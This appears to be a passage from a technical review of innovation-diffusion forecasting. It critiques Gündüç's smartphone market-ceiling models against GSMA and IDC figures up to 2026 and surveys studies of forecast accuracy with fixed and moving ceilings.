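The data cannot test either reason. The series begins after Apple's iOS and Google's Android, the two main phone operating systems, went on sale in 2007 and 2008, so it contains no period without competition. The other systems then almost disappeared, and by 2017 these two had 99.6% of the market. The number of competitors therefore fell while the estimated ceiling rose. A worldwide total also cannot show when smartphones reached each country. Gündüç justifies using a single total by saying that smartphones spread in much the same way everywhere. But *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports that 81% of people in North America used mobile internet on their own device in 2024, compared with 25% in Sub-Saharan Africa.

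### From phones sold to phones in use

The sales data are quarterly and run from the first quarter of 2009 to the first quarter of 2017, which makes 33 observations. Adding them up gives far more phones than there were users, because people replace their phones. Gündüç therefore removes a share of the existing phones in every period:

S(t + 1) = [1 − f(t)]S(t) + n(t + 1), where f(t) = f₀ + f₁t

S is the number of phones in use, n is new sales, and f = f₀ + f₁t is the share of phones that drops out of use each quarter. For Android, f₀ is 0.110 and f₁ is 0.003. For iOS, they are 0.025 and 0.001. If 500 million Android phones are in use at t = 20 and manufacturers sell another 100 million in the next quarter, 17% of the 500 million drop out and 515 million phones are in use at the end of the quarter.

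Gündüç describes f as a yearly loss, but the equation applies it every quarter. The quarterly reading makes more sense, because if the rates were yearly, an iPhone in use in early 2017 would last more than 17 years. At quarterly rates, it would last a little over four years, but an Android phone would last only about 15 months. That is very short even for a cheap phone, so f probably also compensates for other errors, such as user counts that are too low.

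Gündüç chose the coefficients so that the corrected series matched published numbers of users. The models therefore describe the number of phones in use, and their ceilings are limits on that number. Total sales also depend on how often people replace their phones, so they could keep growing after the ceiling stopped rising, or fall while it was still rising.

### Four ceilings

The table shows the estimates for the smartphone category as a whole. The growing ceilings use the exponential, levelling-off and awareness-based formulas given earlier. The error is the standard deviation of the differences between the fitted and recorded numbers. The last two columns are calculated from Gündüç's estimates, counting time from the start of 2009.

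| Ceiling | Estimate | Error (millions) | Ceiling in early 2017 | Phones in use, end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.21 billion | 25.5 | 2.21 billion | 2.20 billion |
| Exponential | 1.01 billion, growing 2.0% a quarter | 15.2 | 1.94 billion | 2.61 billion |
| Levelling off | 3.90 billion in the long run | 13.7 | 1.96 billion | 2.48 billion |
| Awareness (Guseo-Guidolin) | 2.50 billion in the long run | 14.1 | 1.90 billion | 2.37 billion |

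All four curves fit the past data closely, with R-squared values between 0.9989 and 0.9997. The growing ceilings reduce the error by 41% to 46% compared with the constant ceiling. F-tests of the same comparison give values of 44 for the exponential ceiling, 89 for the levelling-off one and 42 for the awareness-based one. These values overstate the evidence because the data are cumulative, so errors in successive quarters are likely to be correlated. If that correlation were 0.8, the 33 observations would contain about as much information as four independent ones, and each growing-ceiling model has at least four parameters.

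The three growing ceilings nearly agree for early 2017 but lead to very different long-run levels. The long-run levels are also more uncertain. The standard error of the levelling-off ceiling's final level is 630 million, and the awareness model's p_c is barely larger than its standard error.

Gündüç reports the same conclusions with and without the growth term. The projections in this section include it because the three growing ceilings then give values within 1% of each other, at about 1.8 billion phones in use in early 2017. Without it, the exponential estimates would give only 1.6 billion.

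The models differ mainly in their forecasts. With the constant ceiling, the number of phones in use grows by about 350 million in 2016, 207 million in 2017, 104 million in 2018 and 22 million in 2020, so the market is nearly saturated soon after the data end. Gündüç regards this early saturation as the model's main failure, since quarterly sales were still rising steeply and published forecasts predicted many more users. The exponential and levelling-off ceilings came closer to those forecasts than the awareness-based one. Gündüç prefers the exponential ceiling for the near future and recommends the levelling-off ceiling for longer forecasts if the forecaster knows the limit.

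Rising quarterly sales are weak evidence that market potential is rising, because they include replacement phones. In the fit that assumes a constant market potential, the number of phones in use was already growing at its fastest in early 2015.

### Android and iOS

Gündüç then modelled the two operating systems as brands that share one ceiling, using three models from the section on competing brands. The first is the model of Krishnan, Bass and Kumar, in which owners of either brand influence buyers equally. The second is Guseo and Mortarino's, and the third is the general model that Peres and colleagues describe, in which every influence has its own coefficient. Gündüç started each fit from 500 random sets of parameters and kept the best result.

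In the brand-level model of Krishnan, Bass and Kumar, the constant ceiling is again 2.21 billion, with an error of 41.4 million. Growing ceilings reduce the error to between 36.6 and 37.7 million, which is only about a tenth lower.

Gündüç reports that forecasts using the levelling-off and awareness-based ceilings also saturate right after 2017 in this model, and that only the exponential ceiling gives correct short-term forecasts. The printed estimates do not support this. With the growth term, the levelling-off ceiling gives 2.44 billion phones in use at the end of 2020, a third more than in early 2017 and only 5% below the exponential ceiling's 2.56 billion. The case for preferring the exponential ceiling is therefore weaker than Gündüç suggests.

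The study also concludes that Android and iOS help each other, because the coefficients for influence between them are positive. The table compares the estimates from the two models that measure this influence, both of which use an exponential ceiling.

| Influence | General model | Guseo and Mortarino's model |
|---|---|---|
| Android owners on Android buyers | 0.266 | 0.219 |
| iOS owners on Android buyers | 0.060 | 0.107 |
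| Android owners on iOS buyers | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| iOS owners on iOS buyers | 0.0001 | 0.141 |

Both models estimate a positive influence between brands, but nearly all their other estimates differ. In the general model, iPhone owners have practically no influence on other iPhone buyers, while in the other model this is one of the stronger effects. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, so the fit doesn't show which set of coefficients is right. Gündüç tried two methods of estimating the uncertainty of these parameters, and neither gave satisfactory results.

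Every version with two brands also puts Android's coefficient of innovation at exactly zero. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody would have bought an Android phone without the example of other smartphone owners, however much Google and the phone makers advertised. More likely, the estimate is zero because that was the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed.

In all three models, market potential depends only on time and not on which brands are present, so even reliable positive coefficients would not show that competition raised it.

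### How strong the forecasting test was

Gündüç's forecasting test extends each fitted curve to 2020 and compares it with a published forecast of the number of smartphone users. Agreement between the two does not show that either is right. The forecasters may have assumed continued growth, in which case a curve that keeps growing will match their forecast regardless of the actual number of users.

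The benchmark also came from the same source as some of the user counts that Gündüç used to set the discard rates, so the models were partly continuing a curve that had already shaped their data. With an exponential ceiling, the model of Krishnan, Bass and Kumar had an error of 37.7 million on the recorded sales but only 12.2 million on the forecast. A model would normally match the data it was fitted to better than the future, but a published forecast lacks the ups and downs of real sales.

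Professional forecasts of this market can overestimate growth. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2022* (2022) forecast that the number of mobile internet users would rise from 4.2 billion in 2021 to 5.0 billion in 2025. The actual total was 4.8 billion, according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνολογία* (2026), a Greek news report on GSMA's latest figures. The forecast overestimated the total by only 4%, but it overestimated growth by about a third.

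Another possible explanation for the failure of the constant ceiling is that it was estimated too low. The estimate of 2.21 billion was close to the number of smartphone users that Gündüç gives for 2017. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that a fixed ceiling estimated before a technology has finished spreading tends to be close to the latest count. If the estimate was too low by 20%, the typical error they found, the true ceiling was about 2.8 billion, and the number of users could still have grown by another 50% after 2016. Up to 2020, an underestimated fixed ceiling would therefore look much the same as a moving one.

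The exponential ceiling cannot be right for long. It doubles about every nine years, reaching 2.6 billion at the end of 2020 and 3.9 billion at the end of 2025. In 2032 it passes 6.6 billion, about the number of users there would be if 81% of the world's 2024 population used smartphones, as in North America. In early 2035 it passes eight billion, about the world's entire population in 2024.

### Users after 2017

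GSMA's yearly count of people who use mobile internet on their own device is a good check on the forecasts. Counting connections instead of people would cause a large error, since GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026) reports 8.8 billion mobile connections but only 5.8 billion subscribers. GSMA's count still differs from the number of smartphone owners, because some people go online with simpler phones.

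The series was also much higher than Gündüç's from the start. It gives 2.85 billion users in 2016, when the fitted curves have about 1.8 billion phones in use. Comparing levels would therefore favour whichever ceiling gave the highest number, so the table compares growth since the end of 2016. The actual figures up to 2024 are from GSMA, and the 2025 figure is from Skai.gr.

| End of year | Mobile internet users | Actual growth | Constant | Exponential | Levelling off | Awareness |
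|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.55 billion | 25% | 17% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| 2020 | 4.04 billion | 42% | 21% | 49% | 42% | 36% |
| 2022 | 4.38 billion | 54% | 22% | 75% | 54% | 41% |
| 2024 | 4.72 billion | 66% | 22% | 105% | 65% | 43% |
| 2025 | 4.8 billion | 68% | 22% | 122% | 70% | 43% |

Gündüç rightly rejected the constant ceiling, whose forecast was wrong from the beginning. For two years after the data ended, the choice of growing ceiling made almost no difference. By 2020 the exponential ceiling was too high, and by 2025 its predicted growth was nearly twice the actual growth. Gündüç preferred the exponential ceiling, but the forecast with the levelling-off ceiling stayed within two percentage points of actual growth for nine years.

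Some of this accuracy must be luck. The estimated long-run level of the levelling-off ceiling had a standard error equal to 16% of the estimate, so slightly different data could have given a noticeably different forecast. The result is still striking for a model with four parameters and no information about prices or countries.

The difference between mobile internet users and smartphone owners could also matter, because people who switched from a simple phone to a smartphone after 2016 add to the number of smartphones but not to GSMA's count of mobile internet users. GSMA put smartphones at 75% of 8.3 billion connections in 2021 and expected them to reach 84% of 8.8 billion in 2025. Smartphone connections would therefore grow by 19%, compared with 14% for the levelling-off ceiling, 37% for the exponential ceiling and 3% for the awareness-based ceiling. The levelling-off ceiling is still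 the closest, although it now looks a little low.

In 2022, the number of users passed the level that a 20% estimation error would allow, and it kept rising. A typical estimation error is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but a fixed ceiling with a larger error remains possible. The number of new users per year fell from 430 million in 2017 to 190 million in 2024, and a Bass-type curve with a higher fixed ceiling and a long tail would also produce a gradual slowdown.

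Network coverage is better evidence than the sales data that the current ceiling moved, because people cannot use mobile internet where there is no network. GSMA estimates that 1.38 billion people lived outside mobile broadband coverage in 2015 and 300 million in 2024. Wider coverage and population growth together raised the number of people within coverage from 6.1 billion to 7.8 billion, or about 3% a year. This supports the globalisation part of Gündüç's argument, but the growth was far slower than the exponential ceiling's 8% a year.

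Coverage is also no longer the main obstacle. In 2024, 3.1 billion people had mobile internet coverage but did not use it, and another 710 million used it only on a shared device or someone else's. Almost 90% of the growth that year came from low- and middle-income countries. The remaining market potential therefore depends mostly on whether people in those countries can afford a phone and want one.

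### Shipments after 2017

Manufacturers shipped about 1.47 billion smartphones to shops and operators in 2017, close to the highest annual total so far. In January 2026 the market research firm IDC (2026) put the 2025 total at 1.26 billion, a figure later revised to 1.27 billion. Over those eight years, shipments fell by 14% while the number of mobile internet users rose by 46%.

Both can be true because most phones sold are replacements. In 2017 there were about 430 million new users, so roughly 1.04 billion phones went to people who already had one. That equals 32% of all users, or about one replacement per user every three years. In 2025 there were only 160 million new users and about 1.11 billion replacements. Replacement sales were slightly higher than in 2017 because there were many more owners, though each replaced a phone only about every four and a third years. These figures are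 rough, because some people have two phones and some new users start with a second-hand one.

Phone makers need to forecast shipments, so the next table converts Gündüç's four ceilings into shipments for 2025 by adding replacements to the growth in phones in use. One column sets the replacement rate so that each model reproduces 2017 shipments. The other lowers that rate by 27%, the fall in replacement calculated above for 2017 to 2025.

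| Ceiling | 2025 shipments, replacement as in 2017 | 2025 shipments, slower replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.38 billion | 1.01 billion |
| Exponential | 2.69 billion | 2.04 billion |
| Levelling off | 1.90 billion | 1.41 billion |
| Awareness | 1.53 billion | 1.11 billion |
| Actual | 1.27 billion | 1.27 billion |

The constant ceiling gives the best forecast of shipments if people keep replacing their phones as often as they did in 2017. This is because two errors cancel: the forecast has far too few owners, but assumes they replace their phones far too often. With the slower replacement rate, it is 21% too low, and the levelling-off and awareness-based ceilings are closest, with errors of 11% and 12%. The exponential ceiling gives the worst forecast at either rate.

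Even with the right ceiling for users, a manufacturer in 2017 would have built too many factories, because it could not have known the later replacement rate. When most potential buyers already own a product, a small change in how long they keep it can outweigh several years of growth in the ceiling. In 2025, only about one in eight phones shipped went to a new user.

### The memory shortage of 2026

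Shipments then fell sharply because the memory chips used in phones became more expensive, which had little to do with saturation. Data centres for artificial intelligence have been using a growing share of the world's supply of these chips. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory costs rose by about 350% in a year. Manufacturers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier, the largest quarterly fall on record.

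IDC also revised its forecasts during 2026. In August, it expected shipments to fall 16.7% that year and the average price to rise 27.6% to $581 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). By December, it expected a smaller fall of 14.0% but had cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. The new forecast for 2027 was 953 million, the first total below a billion since 2012 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects memory to remain scarce until the second half of 2028, and its December forecast shows a modest recovery to 982 million phones that year (快科技, 2026, *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部*).

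| Year | Shipments | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.47 billion | Recorded |
| 2025 | 1.27 billion | Recorded |
| 2026 | 1.09 billion | Forecast |
| 2027 | 953 million | Forecast |
| 2028 | 982 million | Forecast |

Part of the fall in 2026 comes from changes in when people buy phones. IDC reported that shipments rose by 2.3% in the last quarter of 2025, helped by customers who bought early because they expected higher prices. It also found that many buyers responded to the price rises by keeping their phones longer. Even with no first-time buyers in 2027, 953 million phones that year would be enough to replace every user's phone once every five years. Shipments could therefore fall by a quarter in two years without any fall in the number of users.

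Higher prices may still lower market potential among people who do not yet have a phone. Gangwar reports that IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. First-time buyers in poorer countries are most likely to choose these phones. GSMA (2026) warned in September that three billion people remained offline and called for affordable smartphones in low- and middle-income countries. The number of new users fell from 190 million in 2024 to 160 million in 2025, before most of the price rises.

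IDC's forecasts imply that the average smartphone price will rise by about 50% between 2025 and 2027. A ceiling tied to price would handle this badly. With the price elasticity of 0.5 used in an earlier example, the ceiling would fall by 18%, and because the market is nearly saturated, the growth term would produce a loss of almost 900 million users. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to keep existing owners in the ceiling, as with the end of a subsidy, and model replacements separately.

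Gündüç's ceilings depend only on time, so none of them could have predicted the shortage. The 2026 shipment figures are therefore weak evidence about which ceiling was right. The number of new users in 2026 and 2027 will be more informative. The levelling-off ceiling implies that use will grow by about 2.5% in 2026, or roughly 120 million people on GSMA's count. A much smaller increase would suggest that higher prices had lowered the current ceiling or at least delayed first purchases.

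## Forecast accuracy across many products

Models with a ceiling that levelled off gave good forecasts of smartphone use for nine years, while those with a fixed ceiling failed almost at once. For 2G and 3G subscriptions in five countries, a moving ceiling did slightly better than fixed ones. Finding out how typical these results are means comparing models over many products and checking their forecasts against later data. Most such comparisons favour simple models with a fixed ceiling when past sales are the only information.

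### Meade and Islam's principles

Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, drew four principles from the research up to that time:

1. No single diffusion model is best for all products.
2. Unconditional forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are difficult to beat.
3. Simpler diffusion models tend to forecast better than more complex ones.
4. Short-term forecasts are a good guide to whether a model suits a product.

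An unconditional forecast does not depend on assumed future values of anything else, such as price or income.

*Forecasting with growth curves* (1995) compares 17 models fitted to 25 series on telephone ownership in 15 countries. It scores their forecasts over the last 10 or 11 years, which is long enough for a wrong ceiling to cause large errors. It uses two measures of error. Mean absolute percentage error is the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual figure. Root mean square error gives more weight to large errors because it squares them before averaging.

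Meade and Islam later sorted 29 models into three classes by when growth is fastest (*Technological forecasting*, 1998). They chose among the models by how well each fitted the data and how stable it was. Identifying a suitable class was easier than identifying a single best model, so they combined forecasts from several. For example, if one curve levels off at 40% of households and another at 60%, their simple average levels off at 50%.

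Forecasts of the British market for business telephones allow a direct comparison of fixed and changing ceilings. Demand there depends heavily on business confidence, so the changing ceiling was tied to economic variables. It gave a better idea of how mature the market was, but its forecasts were not significantly better than those with a fixed ceiling. Much of its promise disappeared once the forecasts had to use predicted values of the economic variables instead of actual ones. In the Greek electricity system, by contrast, socio-economic variables did improve logistic forecasts.

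Results for electronics are also more favourable to moving ceilings. In *An evaluation of the time-varying extended logistic, simple logistic, and Gompertz models*, Trappey and Wu (2008) used data on 22 electronic products to compare a logistic curve with a time-varying ceiling against two curves with fixed ceilings, the ordinary logistic and the Gompertz. Growth peaks at 37% of the ceiling in the Gompertz curve, instead of 50% in the ordinary logistic. They preferred the time-varying curve when the sales history was short. Chun-Peng Chen, in *The Test of Technological Forecasting Models*, a thesis that Trappey supervised, also found that the time-varying curve fitted and forecast well. But the Gompertz curve did better when the forecaster could find a suitable ceiling for it, so the moving ceiling may have been making up for the lack of a good fixed one.

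### Simple extrapolation

A diffusion model takes effort to fit, so it should at least forecast better than the usual benchmark, the naive forecast, which assumes that next year's figure will equal this year's. In the 2001 handbook that contains Meade and Islam's principles, J. Scott Armstrong's chapter *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* reports a test by Schnaars on 98 yearly series of consumer product sales. For forecasts up to five years ahead, the naive forecast was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods. The test did not include diffusion models, but it shows that the naive forecast can be hard to beat.

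MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, tested four diffusion models on 25 data series for technologies that newer ones were replacing. The Bass model and the logistic curve performed best. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three observations matched or beat both models, as well as an average of the 25 series adjusted to the same scale and the forecasts of 250 British managers. The managers forecast better from tables than from graphs, and their forecasts from tables beat every diffusion model.

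MacRae's results bear only indirectly on the choice of ceiling. A technology in decline has already passed its peak, and forecasters mostly need to know how fast it will fall. The straight line's success is still informative because every S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle.

In the worked example, a straight line that continues the current growth in adopters from the peak in year 9 is 5% too high by year 12 and 22% too high by year 15. A line drawn the same way in year 4, well before the peak, is already 24% too low after three years. A straight line is therefore a serious alternative to a diffusion model around the peak and over short horizons. Before the peak, it misses the acceleration in adoption, which a diffusion model at least allows for.

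After the peak, a forecaster can combine the two approaches. Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2011), in *On the combination of exponential smoothing and diffusion forecasts*, started from Holt's damped trend, a standard method that continues recent growth but shrinks it by a constant factor φ each period. If S is the current level and T the current growth per period, the forecast approaches S + Tφ/(1 − φ). They took the ceiling, m, from a fitted diffusion curve and chose the φ that makes the forecast end there:

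φ = (m − S)/(m − S + T)

If there are 20 subscribers per 100 people, the number grew by 1 in the last half-year, and the ceiling is 30, then φ is 0.91. Growth over the next four half-years is then 0.91, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.68 per 100 people.

The method was tested on broadband subscriptions in the United States and in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The table gives the mean absolute percentage errors for the OECD.

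| Months ahead | Logistic curve | Trend towards logistic ceiling | Gompertz curve | Trend towards Gompertz ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 18 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 24 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 10.9% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

The damped trend was more accurate at every horizon than the diffusion curve that supplied its ceiling, and this was true for the United States as well. Six months ahead, the choice of ceiling made little difference. From 18 months, the trend towards the logistic ceiling had less than half the error of the trend towards the higher Gompertz ceiling. The evidence is thin because there were only two series, and the OECD total includes American subscribers. Christodoulos and colleagues also interpolated some of the half-yearly figures from yearly ones, which makes a series smoother and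 easier to forecast.

### Why an extra parameter can make forecasts worse

An extra parameter never worsens the fit to past data. Bewley and Fiebig (1988) made this point about their own four-parameter curve in *A flexible logistic growth model with applications in telecommunications*, and argued that the ceiling and the approach to it matter more for forecasting. An extra parameter can make forecasts worse because it adapts partly to random fluctuations in past sales, which the forecast then projects into the future.

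Suppose that a market's ceiling grows by 1% a year. A forecaster who ignores this growth will have a ceiling that is about 10% too low after ten years. An estimate of the growth rate from a short sales history might have a standard error of three percentage points, and an error of that size would make the ceiling about 35% too high or 26% too low after ten years. Ignoring the growth is the better choice in this example.

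If market potential grows at rate δ and the standard error of the estimated rate is s, a forecast that omits growth has a typical error of about δh after h years, and one that estimates it has an error of about sh. Estimating the rate improves the forecast only if δ is larger than s. This rule is too favorable to a changing market potential, because the extra parameter also makes the estimates of p, q and m less certain. Both errors grow with the horizon, so the choice matters little for next year's forecast but a great deal for one ten years ahead.

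More data reduce s, and an outside figure, such as an official population projection, removes the need to estimate the growth rate at all.

*Forecasting New Product Life Cycle Curves* (2018) covers 170 Dell computer products, with more than four million units ordered over three and a half years. Fourth-order polynomials, flexible curves with five coefficients, fitted past orders best, but triangles and trapezoids gave the best forecasts. In these shapes, orders rise in a straight line, sometimes stay level for a while, and fall in a straight line. Forecasters grouped similar past products and used the typical shape of each group. The improvement therefore came partly from pooling, which is much easier with a shape that has few parameters.

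### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few recent tests compare forecasts with fixed and growing ceilings on the same held-out data. The main one is in Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), part of which was written with Joel Dyer, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer. It covers energy technologies and supplements a much larger test of fixed ceilings on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones.

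In the larger test, Wagenvoort and his co-authors cut off each history when the technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its final level, and forecast the rest. They compared the logistic and Gompertz curves with a Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which lies between them and grows fastest at 46.5% of its ceiling. The table shows the average errors converted into factors, where a factor of two means the typical forecast was half or twice the actual figure.

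| Share of final level at the forecast date | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Forecasts made just after the peak were much more accurate than those made long before it. The thesis describes forecasts from the 5% point as typically within a factor of two, but the errors it reports are natural logarithms, which correspond to a factor of about 2.5. The Gompertz curve has the smallest errors from the 10% point onwards, but it is biased. Its forecasts from the 5% point were typically about half the actual figure.

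Forecast errors were larger midway through diffusion than at the end. Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its final level were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 at 10% of that level, 2.8 at 50% and 2.4 at the end. Underestimated growth explains much of this pattern. In a simulation, a growth rate 25% too low produced the largest errors in the middle of diffusion, even when the ceiling was correct.

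The Bass model did substantially worse than the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, and its forecasts were too low. Wagenvoort draws no strong conclusion from this, because the test fixed q at 14 times p and used starting assumptions designed for the Bertalanffy-Richards curve. Extra parameters again did not help when the thesis let the shape of that curve vary between technologies. Point forecasts were about as accurate as before, but the ranges around them became less reliable.

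The test provides little evidence about how often ceilings move, because Wagenvoort kept only technologies with a nearly complete S-curve from an initial 1,362 series. A technology whose ceiling was still rising at the end of the data would probably have been excluded, so the selection favours models with a fixed ceiling.

The energy test partly fills this gap. Wagenvoort forecast 30 years of gas and hydropower output in three ways: with a fixed ceiling, with a ceiling that grows by 2% a year, and with a fixed ceiling on the technology's share of all energy. The 2% comes from the growth of world energy demand, because a single technology's output contains too little information to separate growth in the ceiling from adoption.

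When the forecast assumed a fixed ceiling on output, actual output rose above the whole forecast range. This was almost inevitable, because a ceiling growing 2% a year rises by about 80% over 30 years. With a growing ceiling, the central forecast was close to actual output. The forecast of shares was also reasonable, although some actual shares fell outside its 95% range.

Wagenvoort chose gas and hydropower because he expected a growing ceiling to suit them. Nuclear power and traditional biomass, such as firewood, declined over recent decades even as total demand grew, so a ceiling growing at 2% would have been wrong for both. A fixed ceiling can also be far too high. A forecast from 1974 put nuclear output in 2024 at about 11,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times the actual 2,500, because the data contained no sign of the accidents and regulation that followed.

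Wagenvoort forecast solar and wind power 15 years ahead from 2010, and the fixed and growing ceilings gave almost the same results. Solar power supplied only 0.04% of the world's useful energy in 2010, so the ceiling had hardly begun to slow its growth. Actual solar output was in the upper part of the forecast range throughout. Short-term forecasts made this early cannot test the ceiling, which limits Meade and Islam's fourth principle.

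Early home solar adoption is hard to forecast even over short horizons. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fits several models to 33 quarters of adoptions and tests them on the next five. The Bass model's mean absolute percentage error was 47%, compared with 16% for a model of how individual households decide when to buy. The Bass model's estimated p and q imply that adoption peaks about 96 quarters after the start, so the data covered only about a third of the time to the peak. The household model also used information that the Bass model lacked, so the difference in error does not show how much a changing market potential would have helped.

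Other recent studies judge their models by fit alone. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fits a logistic curve to home solar installations up to May 2024 and estimates a ceiling of 118,600, only 6% above the 112,086 already installed. The study concludes that growth is quickly approaching saturation. This may be true, but fixed ceilings estimated before diffusion ends tend to be close to the latest count anyway. A few more years of installation data would show whether the conclusion is right.

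*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve sets the ceiling for companies' use of AI too low, because each wave of technology raises it, as happened with electricity and computing. The index instead uses three overlapping curves, for earlier machine learning, generative AI and autonomous AI. Their ceilings on the index's scale are 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5, which add up to 10, the same as the single curve's ceiling. The ceiling therefore rises in steps, but its final level is unchanged.

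*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) models weekly users of an AI document-analysis tool among 1,200 employees of one large company. A two-component model had a root mean square error of 0.41, compared with 1.84 for the Bass model and 1.76 for the logistic. These errors measure how closely each model matches the data used to fit it. Use dipped and then recovered, a pattern that neither the Bass nor the logistic curve can reproduce. The company had 1,200 possible users throughout, so the recovery is better evidence that people returned to an improved tool than that market potential rose.

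### Setting the ceiling from outside the sales data

A forecaster can set the ceiling from population figures by dividing the population into segments, as Robert Fildes of the Lancaster Centre for Forecasting recommended in a presentation to the International Telecommunication Union. For personal telephone subscriptions, he split people by age, then by college attendance, income or retirement. The forecaster multiplies the predicted demand in each segment by the projected number of people in it.

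Suppose two million people have high incomes and 60% of them might subscribe, while three million have low incomes and 30% might. The ceiling on subscribers is then 2.1 million. If 500,000 people move into the high-income group over the next five years, it rises to 2.25 million. The forecaster can calculate this increase without estimating it from sales.

*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) sets the ceiling for each level of automation at the projected number of new vehicles registered while that level is on sale, up to 2050. It then uses the Bass model for slow, baseline and fast scenarios. Nobody can check the accuracy of these forecasts yet. The projected registrations are probably the most reliable part, since it is harder to predict when driverless vehicles will go on sale.

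Ceilings set from outside have a mixed record. The forecast for DirecTV, which relied partly on a survey of buying intentions, came close to actual subscriptions, while national ceilings for mobile phones based on literacy and income were several times too low. In *The challenges of pre launch forecasting of adoption time series*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) reviewed forecasts made before a product's launch and concluded that no single method is likely to be accurate, because the task combines several kinds of estimates and choices. They still recommended putting formal models at the core of the process.

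Wagenvoort's thesis shows how much a perfect outside estimate of the ceiling would help. He gave the model each technology's final ceiling, fitted the rest of the curve to early data, and predicted when the technology would reach given shares of that ceiling. With data up to 10% of the ceiling, the typical prediction was 1.6 years too late for the halfway point and 6 years too late for 90%. With data up to only 2.5%, the predictions were 7.9 and 12.1 years too late, so a forecaster who knows the ceiling exactly can still be wrong by a decade about when a market will fill up.

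Since nobody knows the ceiling exactly, Wagenvoort's forecasts start from a range of possible ceilings and give more weight to those that fit the data better. The widest range he tried gave the largest errors, a narrower range used for every technology gave smaller ones, and ranges that depended on each technology's stage of diffusion gave the smallest. Wagenvoort knew the stage from each technology's complete history, but a forecaster would have to judge it from an unfinished curve and would sometimes get it wrong.

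Forecasting with several separate ceilings is simpler and shows which decisions depend on the ceiling. The table gives the years in which world solar capacity would reach four International Energy Agency targets, according to Wagenvoort's calculations. Capacity was about 2.2 terawatts in 2024.

| Assumed ceiling | 5.5 terawatts | 12.5 terawatts | 17.8 terawatts | 24.2 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
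| 10 terawatts | 2033 | Never | Never | Never |
| 26 terawatts | 2030 | 2035 | 2039 | 2049 |
| 40 terawatts | 2029 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |

Raising the forecast's market ceiling from 26 to 40 terawatts makes the predicted date for reaching the nearest target one year earlier and the furthest target ten years earlier. A manufacturer deciding how many panels to make over the next five years can use either ceiling, but a government planning its electricity grid for 2050 should prepare for both.

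The range also has to be wide enough. In *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* (1995), also by Meade and Islam, they explain that these ranges are hard to calculate for growth curves, partly because planners need one that covers a whole period instead of a single date. In Wagenvoort's test with known ceilings and data up to 10% of the ceiling, the 90% range for the date of the halfway point contained the actual date only 45% of the time. Widening the ranges in line with past errors raised this to 76%, still below the intended 90%.

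Wagenvoort's 90% range for the world's solar output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold difference. The range is so wide because early sales give little information about the ceiling. A single forecast would not show that uncertainty, whether its ceiling was fixed or moving.
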